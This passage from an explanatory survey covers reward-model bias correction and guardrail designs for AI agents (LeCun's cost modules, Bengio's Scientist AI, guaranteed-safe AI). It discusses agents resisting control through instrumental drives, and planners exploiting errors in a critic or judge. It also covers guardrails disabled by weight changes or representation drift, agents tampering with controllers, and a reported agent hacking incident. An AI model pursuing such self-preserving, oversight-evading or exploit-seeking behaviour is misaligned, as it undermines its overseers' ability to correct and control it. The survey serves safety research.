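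The theory behind Crome assumes that a rewrite changes exactly one quality and that changing a quality never changes an irrelevant feature. Real rewrites do not work this way, since making an explanation clearer often makes it longer. The tie pairs are meant to compensate for this, and in the experiments every version with tie pairs did better than the version without them.

### Repairs that move the problem

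Newer methods vary these two ideas. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal factors. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link between the reward and what the prompt asked for, which raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6 per cent. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) suppress neurons associated with listed biases, altering less than 2 per cent of the model's neurons. Moya and colleagues show that a model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally. They therefore train on the ties with the largest score differences, and need fewer ties to match the benefit of random selection.

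Correcting one bias can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small language model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely explanation is that the model shortened its answers by dropping hedges, which reward models tend to score lower anyway.

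Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. Whether the bias has moved depends on what the language model produces once it is optimized for the corrected reward, and the collection may not contain such answers. Developers have to train the model on the new reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then measure other features of the answers too. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out a moved bias. Crome's gains on RewardBench are evidence that it ranks answers better, but they cannot rule out a moved bias either.

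Corrections can also overshoot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained reward models on altered pairs to discourage five biases. The models' mismatch with human judgements fell by 22.8 per cent for vague answers, but it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy because the original models already rewarded flattery less than people did.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

All these methods need a judgement that the ratings cannot supply. Wang and colleagues must name the irrelevant feature, and Moya and colleagues must know how to alter it. Crome needs no list of irrelevant features, but its language model has to identify the relevant qualities, and this is also context that humans supply, through the training text. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features belong in which group.

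Whether a feature such as length should affect the reward often depends on the situation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a reward that always ignored length would be a poor measure of a summary's quality. Similarly, whether a response should agree with the user depends on whether the user is right.

Even a perfect causal analysis would identify only what causes approval. Suppose researchers add a compliment to a random half of answers and raters choose those answers more often. A correct causal analysis would then count the compliment as a cause of approval, but that would not settle whether an AI system ought to flatter people. Wang and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote, saying that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true.

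Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or made them up on the spot. They also found that removing the least consistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that raters' working conditions may also shift what they reward.

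Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer when asked again later and when the question is reworded. These checks can remove random or careless ratings, but not a consistent bias. A rater who always picks the flattering answer would pass both checks, even if she would rather have been told about a mistake in her tax return.

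## Objectives and safety limits attached to a world model

In preference learning, a model learns what people want through training. In LeCun's 2022 design for intelligent agents, engineers instead write the agent's basic drives and safety limits themselves. The agent checks each plan against those limits before acting. It needs a world model to do this, because the limits apply to the states it predicts the plan will lead to.

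### How LeCun's agent chooses an action

LeCun divides the agent into modules, mainly perception, a world model, an *actor* that proposes actions, and a *cost module* that scores states. The agent chooses an action by working through a loop.

1. The perception module turns sensor readings into a representation of the present state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
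4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
6. The agent carries out the first action or two, then starts again.

This is the same model predictive control that JEPA planners use, except that a cost replaces the distance to a goal image. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s)

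The first sum is the *intrinsic cost*. Its terms IC_i are functions that training does not change. LeCun wants them fixed so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, he suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery, and social terms such as finding people's pain unpleasant.

The second sum is the *critic*, a set of learned functions that estimate future intrinsic cost. The agent's memory stores past states with their times and intrinsic costs. Training takes a state from time τ and reduces the error

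‖IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ)‖²

where δ is the delay. If a delivery robot's battery tends to run out ten minutes after it enters a steep street, the critic learns to give the street entrance a high cost while the battery is still full. This saves the agent from simulating all ten minutes.

The weights u_i and v_j come from a *configurator*, a module that adjusts the other modules to suit the task. LeCun says little about how it would learn to do this.

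*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of lecture slides from two years later, splits the objectives by purpose. A *task objective* measures how far a predicted state is from the goal. *Guardrail objectives* are immutable terms meant to ensure safety, and they apply to every state along the way. A long plan has guardrails at each level of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris, where a high-level plan to reach the airport sets the subtask of finding a taxi. A guardrail at the lower level could, for instance, rule out stepping into traffic to stop one.

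### A plan that a guardrail rejects

In a hypothetical example, a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink while a child stands near the direct path. The task objective assigns a penalty of 1 point for each step and 10 points if the knife does not reach the sink. The guardrail assigns a penalty of 100 points if the blade comes within half a metre of a person in any predicted state.

| Plan | Steps | Closest distance to the child | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
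|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 3 | 0.3 m | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Round the table | 5 | 0.9 m | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1.5 m | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot goes round the table, but without the guardrail it would have gone straight across. A guardrail that checked only the final state would have missed the danger, because both routes end with the knife in the sink and the child unharmed.

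The robot rejects the plan to go past the child only if another plan has a lower total. Suppose a chair blocks the way round and the task objective adds 1,000 points for failing to deliver the knife. Going past the child now totals 103 points and waiting totals 1,000, so the robot goes past the child. Engineers could prevent this by making the robot discard every plan that breaks a guardrail, whatever its total. LeCun's slides instead describe guardrails as terms that the agent minimises along with the task objective. The configurator creates a similar weakness, because it could switch off a guardrail by setting its weight to zero, without altering its code. A design that relied on guardrails would have to prevent the configurator from changing their weights.

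The robot's decision also depends on how likely the child is to step into the longer route. If the chance is 10 per cent, the route's expected guardrail cost is 10 and its total is 15, so the robot waits. At 1 per cent the total is 6, and the robot goes. LeCun's slides allow for planning by the average or the worst case. A worst-case planner would wait as long as its model treated the child's step as possible, so it might never move in a busy kitchen. The JEPA planners of 2025 and 2026 described earlier predict a single future, so they can't calculate an average or a worst case.

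The agent may also act without planning. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes training a policy to imitate the planner's choices and using it for practised skills. In this reactive mode, the agent uses neither the world model nor the cost. A robot that learned to carry knives in an empty kitchen might carry them straight across the room when a child is there, and no guardrail would stop it unless the engineers ran the guardrail check separately. Fu and colleagues have already run LeWAM's policy without planning on their physical robot.

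### The case for safety by design

In his slides, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." The argument is strongest as a comparison with language models. Developers make a language model safe by training it on examples of good behaviour, and that behaviour may not carry over to requests unlike those examples. An agent that plans by LeCun's method scores the predicted consequences of an action before choosing it. A clever prompt may give the agent a harmful task, but the guardrails still apply to whatever plan it finds. This requires accurate predictions and the right guardrails, but not good intentions on the agent's part.

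*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that explicit planning would let developers check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out. They would first have to work out what the numbers in the predicted states mean. One commenter called this extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other designs.

Another of LeCun's arguments has aged badly. His 2024 slides give the probability that a language model's answer of n tokens is correct as

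P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer irrecoverably off course. If e were one in a thousand, a proof of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Language models now prove theorems much longer than that, so either e is tiny or the models recover from their mistakes. The case for guardrails does not depend on this formula.

LeCun has kept to his position since leaving Meta and founding AMI Labs, a company that develops JEPA world models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with AI agents, including the OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents. He also said the agents were doing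 exactly what people had asked of them. If so, the request lacked the limits that a guardrail is supposed to supply, and somebody would have had to think of those limits beforehand.

In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun acknowledged that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model completely, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He said objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before they act. Building this ability is not simple, he said, but he considers it a problem that engineering can solve. At the same event he compared AI with aviation, according to a Korean news report, 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that progress is too gradual for a system to take over suddenly.

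The published tests of V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and LeWAM do not show whether guardrails work, because the planners worked towards a goal image and had no guardrail objective. A useful test would add a guardrail objective, have the planner search more extensively in each round, and count how often the real robot broke the limit when the model had predicted that it would not.

### What to write in the intrinsic cost

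The most detailed criticism is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI, and even to safe AI. But he objects that the 2022 paper covers the intrinsic cost in a few phrases, when the agent's whole character depends on it. He asks "exactly what code" the module should contain.

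Some of the drives that LeCun suggests would work against human control. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from recharging. It might persuade people to recharge it, or arrange to recharge itself without asking. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Alignment researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*, in which very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, have the same effect.

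Drives that favour people could offset this, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write them. LeCun's paper mentions feeling good at the sight of joy in nearby humans, and Byrnes tries to turn phrases like this into a procedure.

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
2. Pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether one is praising the robot and whether one is in pain.
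3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the rest.
4. Train a neural network to predict the score, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip. The people are joyful and free of pain, and they are always with the robot and praise it constantly, so the network might give this scene a nearly perfect score. He guesses that some failure of this kind is fairly likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he does not claim that the robot would certainly do this. Honesty would be at least as hard to score, because the cost would have to depend on what a listener comes to believe, which cameras cannot record.

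The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Errors in unfamiliar cases are normal in machine learning, but they are more dangerous here because the planner searches for low scores and therefore tends to find the errors. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a very low cost from the critic. A single plan picked at random would almost never be one of these. A planner that compared 9,000 independent plans, the most that LeWorldModel simulates for one decision, would come across at least one 59 per cent of the time, and would choose it because it looked best. More computing power would let the planner compare more plans, which would make this more likely.

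Engineers could penalise plans that stray far from familiar situations, much as LeWAM's planner applies a small penalty to plans that depart from its policy's proposals. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to stop an agent from learning new things or doing research. He also notes that developers who could read the critic's internal workings might check its judgements directly, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

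The objection is much stronger for an agent that can invent technologies, because its designers can't list the dangers in advance, than for a machine with a narrow job. Engineers can define "within half a metre of a person" well enough for a kitchen robot, and the same is true of LeCun's physical examples, such as force and heat. Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about when mistakes will become apparent. If agents improve gradually and their failures are small at first, engineers can correct the objective as they go, as they did with aircraft. But if a badly specified agent behaves well until it can resist correction, early tests will be misleading. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to solve this problem before they complete the rest of the architecture.

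### A fixed cost and a changing representation

Byrnes's imagined procedure scores video frames, but a commenter on his post pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives representations, not raw images. Byrnes replied that this raises another difficulty, because the world model's representations change as it learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay the same.

The earlier example of a cup and a knife shows how this could disable a guardrail. Suppose the encoder outputs the cup's position c and the knife's position k, in that order, and the guardrail sounds an alarm when the second number exceeds 1. If c = 0 and k = 2, the representation is (0, 2) and the alarm sounds. Now suppose further training rotates the axes by 90 degrees, which the prediction loss does not prevent, so that the encoder outputs (k, −c). The same scene becomes (2, 0), and the alarm does not sound because the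 guardrail's unchanged code now checks the cup's position instead of the knife's.

Engineers have several ways to deal with this, each with a cost.

- *Freeze the encoder.* The developers of V-JEPA 2-AC froze theirs before they trained the predictor. The numbers then keep their meaning, but the agent can't learn to represent a hazard that the encoder never learned to distinguish.
- *Retrain the readout.* A probe can find the knife again after every update. People then have to supply fresh labels each time, and the guardrail is no longer immutable.
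- *Use physical sensors.* A force gauge measures the same thing whatever the encoder does. But it measures only the present, and a planner needs the force in predicted states, which it can get only from the representation.
- *Update slowly.* Roman Leventov, who also commented on the post, regards immutability as very slow learning. He suggests updating the higher levels of the world model only between versions, perhaps with little change over five years, so that people and safety tools can keep up.

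A company whose rivals retrain every few months would find it hard to keep to Leventov's schedule. Following it would also mean giving up much of what LeCun wants from an agent that learns from experience.

Labels also become harder to supply. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed. A representation may emphasise either aspect, depending on how the agent is interpreting the scene. A person who sees only the video can't tell which aspect a given representation emphasises, so they can't say whether it should get a high or low cost.

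The representation can also leave out information that a guardrail needs. In LeCun's design, the configurator directs perception towards whatever matters for the current task. When the task is carrying a knife to the sink, that includes the sink and the obstacles, but perhaps not whether a person further off is asleep or unconscious. A guardrail can't penalise a difference that the representation leaves out, so engineers would have to treat everything the guardrails depend on as relevant to every task.

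### Leventov's modifications

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, answers Byrnes by adding parts to the design. (The H stands for hierarchical, since LeCun's full proposal stacks several JEPAs that predict over different time spans.) The main addition is an *Altruism Controller*, which tracks how much of a plan's score normally comes from concern for people and how much from instrumental concerns, such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving energy may reasonably dominate the planning of an arm movement, but a plan for the whole day should depend mostly on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If the agent produces a day's plan driven mainly by gaining resources, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigures the actor.

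By comparing the sizes of the terms, the controller could catch a plan dominated by self-interest. It would miss the heroin plan, whose score comes almost entirely from the terms that stand for concern for people. The comparison helps only if those terms measure the right thing, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that the agent could tamper with it. He also accepts that H-JEPA "is not provably safe", but adds that the same is true of RLHF and other practical methods. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof, but LeCun claims safety by design, which is a stronger claim than being no worse than RLHF.

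Leventov also proposes extra parts for the critic, trained to judge whether a plan shows sound reasoning in fields such as ethics, psychology and the philosophy of science. He acknowledges that people disagree about these fields and that a network that learns by imitation may not be able to master them. Byrnes replies that he would not know what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered, so disagreement is not the main obstacle.

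Leventov also argues that conflicting drives may be useful. People are torn between selfish and social motives too, and a completely obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The point about obedience is a reasonable warning about misuse, but it does not show that the social motives would win when they need to. Leventov thinks the architecture could work only after an enormous amount of new science, probably with help from other AI systems. He recommends studying it mainly as practice for finding flaws in alignment proposals that AI systems will write.

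*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* gives more weight to the decisions of the people who deploy the agent about how much power it has, how far ahead it may plan and how thoroughly they check its plans. According to the post, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, would multiply the cost by about ten. A company could save money by checking less, so the post concludes that safety would depend heavily on coordination between companies.

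### A model with no goals of its own

LeCun's agent uses one objective function to decide what to pursue and what to avoid. Yoshua Bengio wants the system that judges actions to be separate from any agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

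A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent. Before the agent takes an action a, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In the notation of causal models, the estimate is

P(harm | do(a), D) = Σ_T P(T | D) P(harm | do(a), T)

where D is the data and T ranges over the theories. Suppose a cleaning robot proposes to mix two products. A theory with 95 per cent of the probability implies that the mixture is almost harmless, with a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. A rival theory with the other 5 per cent implies that it gives off a toxic gas, with a 60 per cent chance of harm. The estimate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 3.1 per cent, so a threshold of 1 per cent blocks the action. A system that kept only its favourite theory would have estimated 0.1 per cent and allowed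 it.

Bengio and colleagues studied a stricter rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The rule uses a theory that is both cautious and plausible to set an upper limit on the estimated risk. If a 5 per cent probability counts as plausible, the rule would put the risk from the mixture at up to 60 per cent. This is safer when the favourite theory is wrong, but it blocks more harmless actions.

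The Scientist AI judges plans separately from the agent and is rewarded in training for accurate explanations, so in principle it gains nothing from approving a plan or from gaining power. But an agent that submits thousands of variations until one passes is still searching for the judge's mistakes, just as Byrnes's planner searches for the critic's. "Harm" also still has to be defined. A Scientist AI could learn how people use the word from what they have written, which spares engineers from writing a formula but makes the guardrail depend on those people's judgements. People would still have to set the threshold.

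### Checking plans against a written specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of failure.

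The kitchen robot's longer route passes 0.9 metres from the child, and the specification requires the blade to stay more than 0.5 metres from any person. Suppose that, in the world model, a child moves at most 1 metre per second and the robot can pull the blade out of reach within 0.3 seconds. The child can then come at most 0.3 metres closer, which leaves 0.6 metres, so the verifier approves the route. This calculation covers every movement the child might make within the speed limit, including movements that nobody tested.

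If the child can run at 2 metres per second, the gap may shrink to 0.3 metres. The proof then no longer describes the real kitchen because the world model was wrong, even though the mathematics was correct. The approach therefore needs a model that people can examine and challenge, which is easier with readable equations than with a JEPA's representation. Readable models exist for many machines, but nobody has one for how a conversation affects a person's opinions.

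### What each design needs

| | LeCun's guardrails | Scientist AI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The cost of each predicted state | The probability that a proposed action causes harm | Whether a system or plan meets a specification |
| Causal knowledge | Effects of every action sequence the planner considers | Effects of each proposed action under several theories | Limits on the effects of every action the guarantee covers |
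| What people supply | Guardrail terms, their weights and labels for reading the representation | Data, a meaning for "harm" and a threshold | The specification, and a review of the world model |
| Main weakness | The planner exploits errors in the cost or the model | The theories may omit the true one | The proof may rest on a false model |

All three designs need predictions about interventions, because they judge actions that nobody has taken. None needs individual counterfactuals as long as the limit concerns a physical state, such as the distance between a blade and a child. If "harm" means leaving somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been, each design also needs the coupling between outcomes under different actions, which data alone do not determine.

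The designs would also respond differently to a mistaken cause. If recordings again made gentle grips appear to break cups, a planner with a guardrail against breakages would grip fragile cups firmly, and a verifier that used the same model would approve. A Scientist AI would do better if one of its theories was that the cups broke because they were fragile. That theory and the mistaken one would predict different results from a firm grip, so engineers would know which experiment to run before the robot picks up a glass.
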